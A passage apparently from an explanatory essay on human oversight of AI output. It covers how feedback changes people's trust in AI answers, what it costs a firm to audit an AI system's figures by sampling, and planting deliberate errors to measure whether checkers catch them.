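Feedback gives people that missing information, but it can make them more suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones. This happened in the experiment with city photographs, where people got a warning that the AI was overconfident and a short practice round with feedback on ten photographs. Feedback can also fail completely, as it did when physicians saw the outcome of every treatment decision and still believed in meaningless AI labels.

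At work, feedback is more expensive because somebody first has to find out which figures are wrong. In the opening example, if a system had the break-even error rate of 1.1%, 1% of its figures would contain an error that a check could find. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below break-even, the firm would have to check about 300 randomly chosen figures and find no errors, which would cost $1,500. One analyst is unlikely to do this, but 30 colleagues could each check ten figures and share the results. They would have to start again if the developer changed the model.

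These checks measure the system's errors, but not how many errors the staff miss. To measure that, a firm could plant wrong figures in drafts, count how many its checkers find, and remove the rest before anyone uses the drafts. This would give checkers immediate feedback, and more frequent errors might keep them alert. The planted errors would take time to create and find, and checkers who expected them might reject more correct figures, so the firm would need to count those rejections too.
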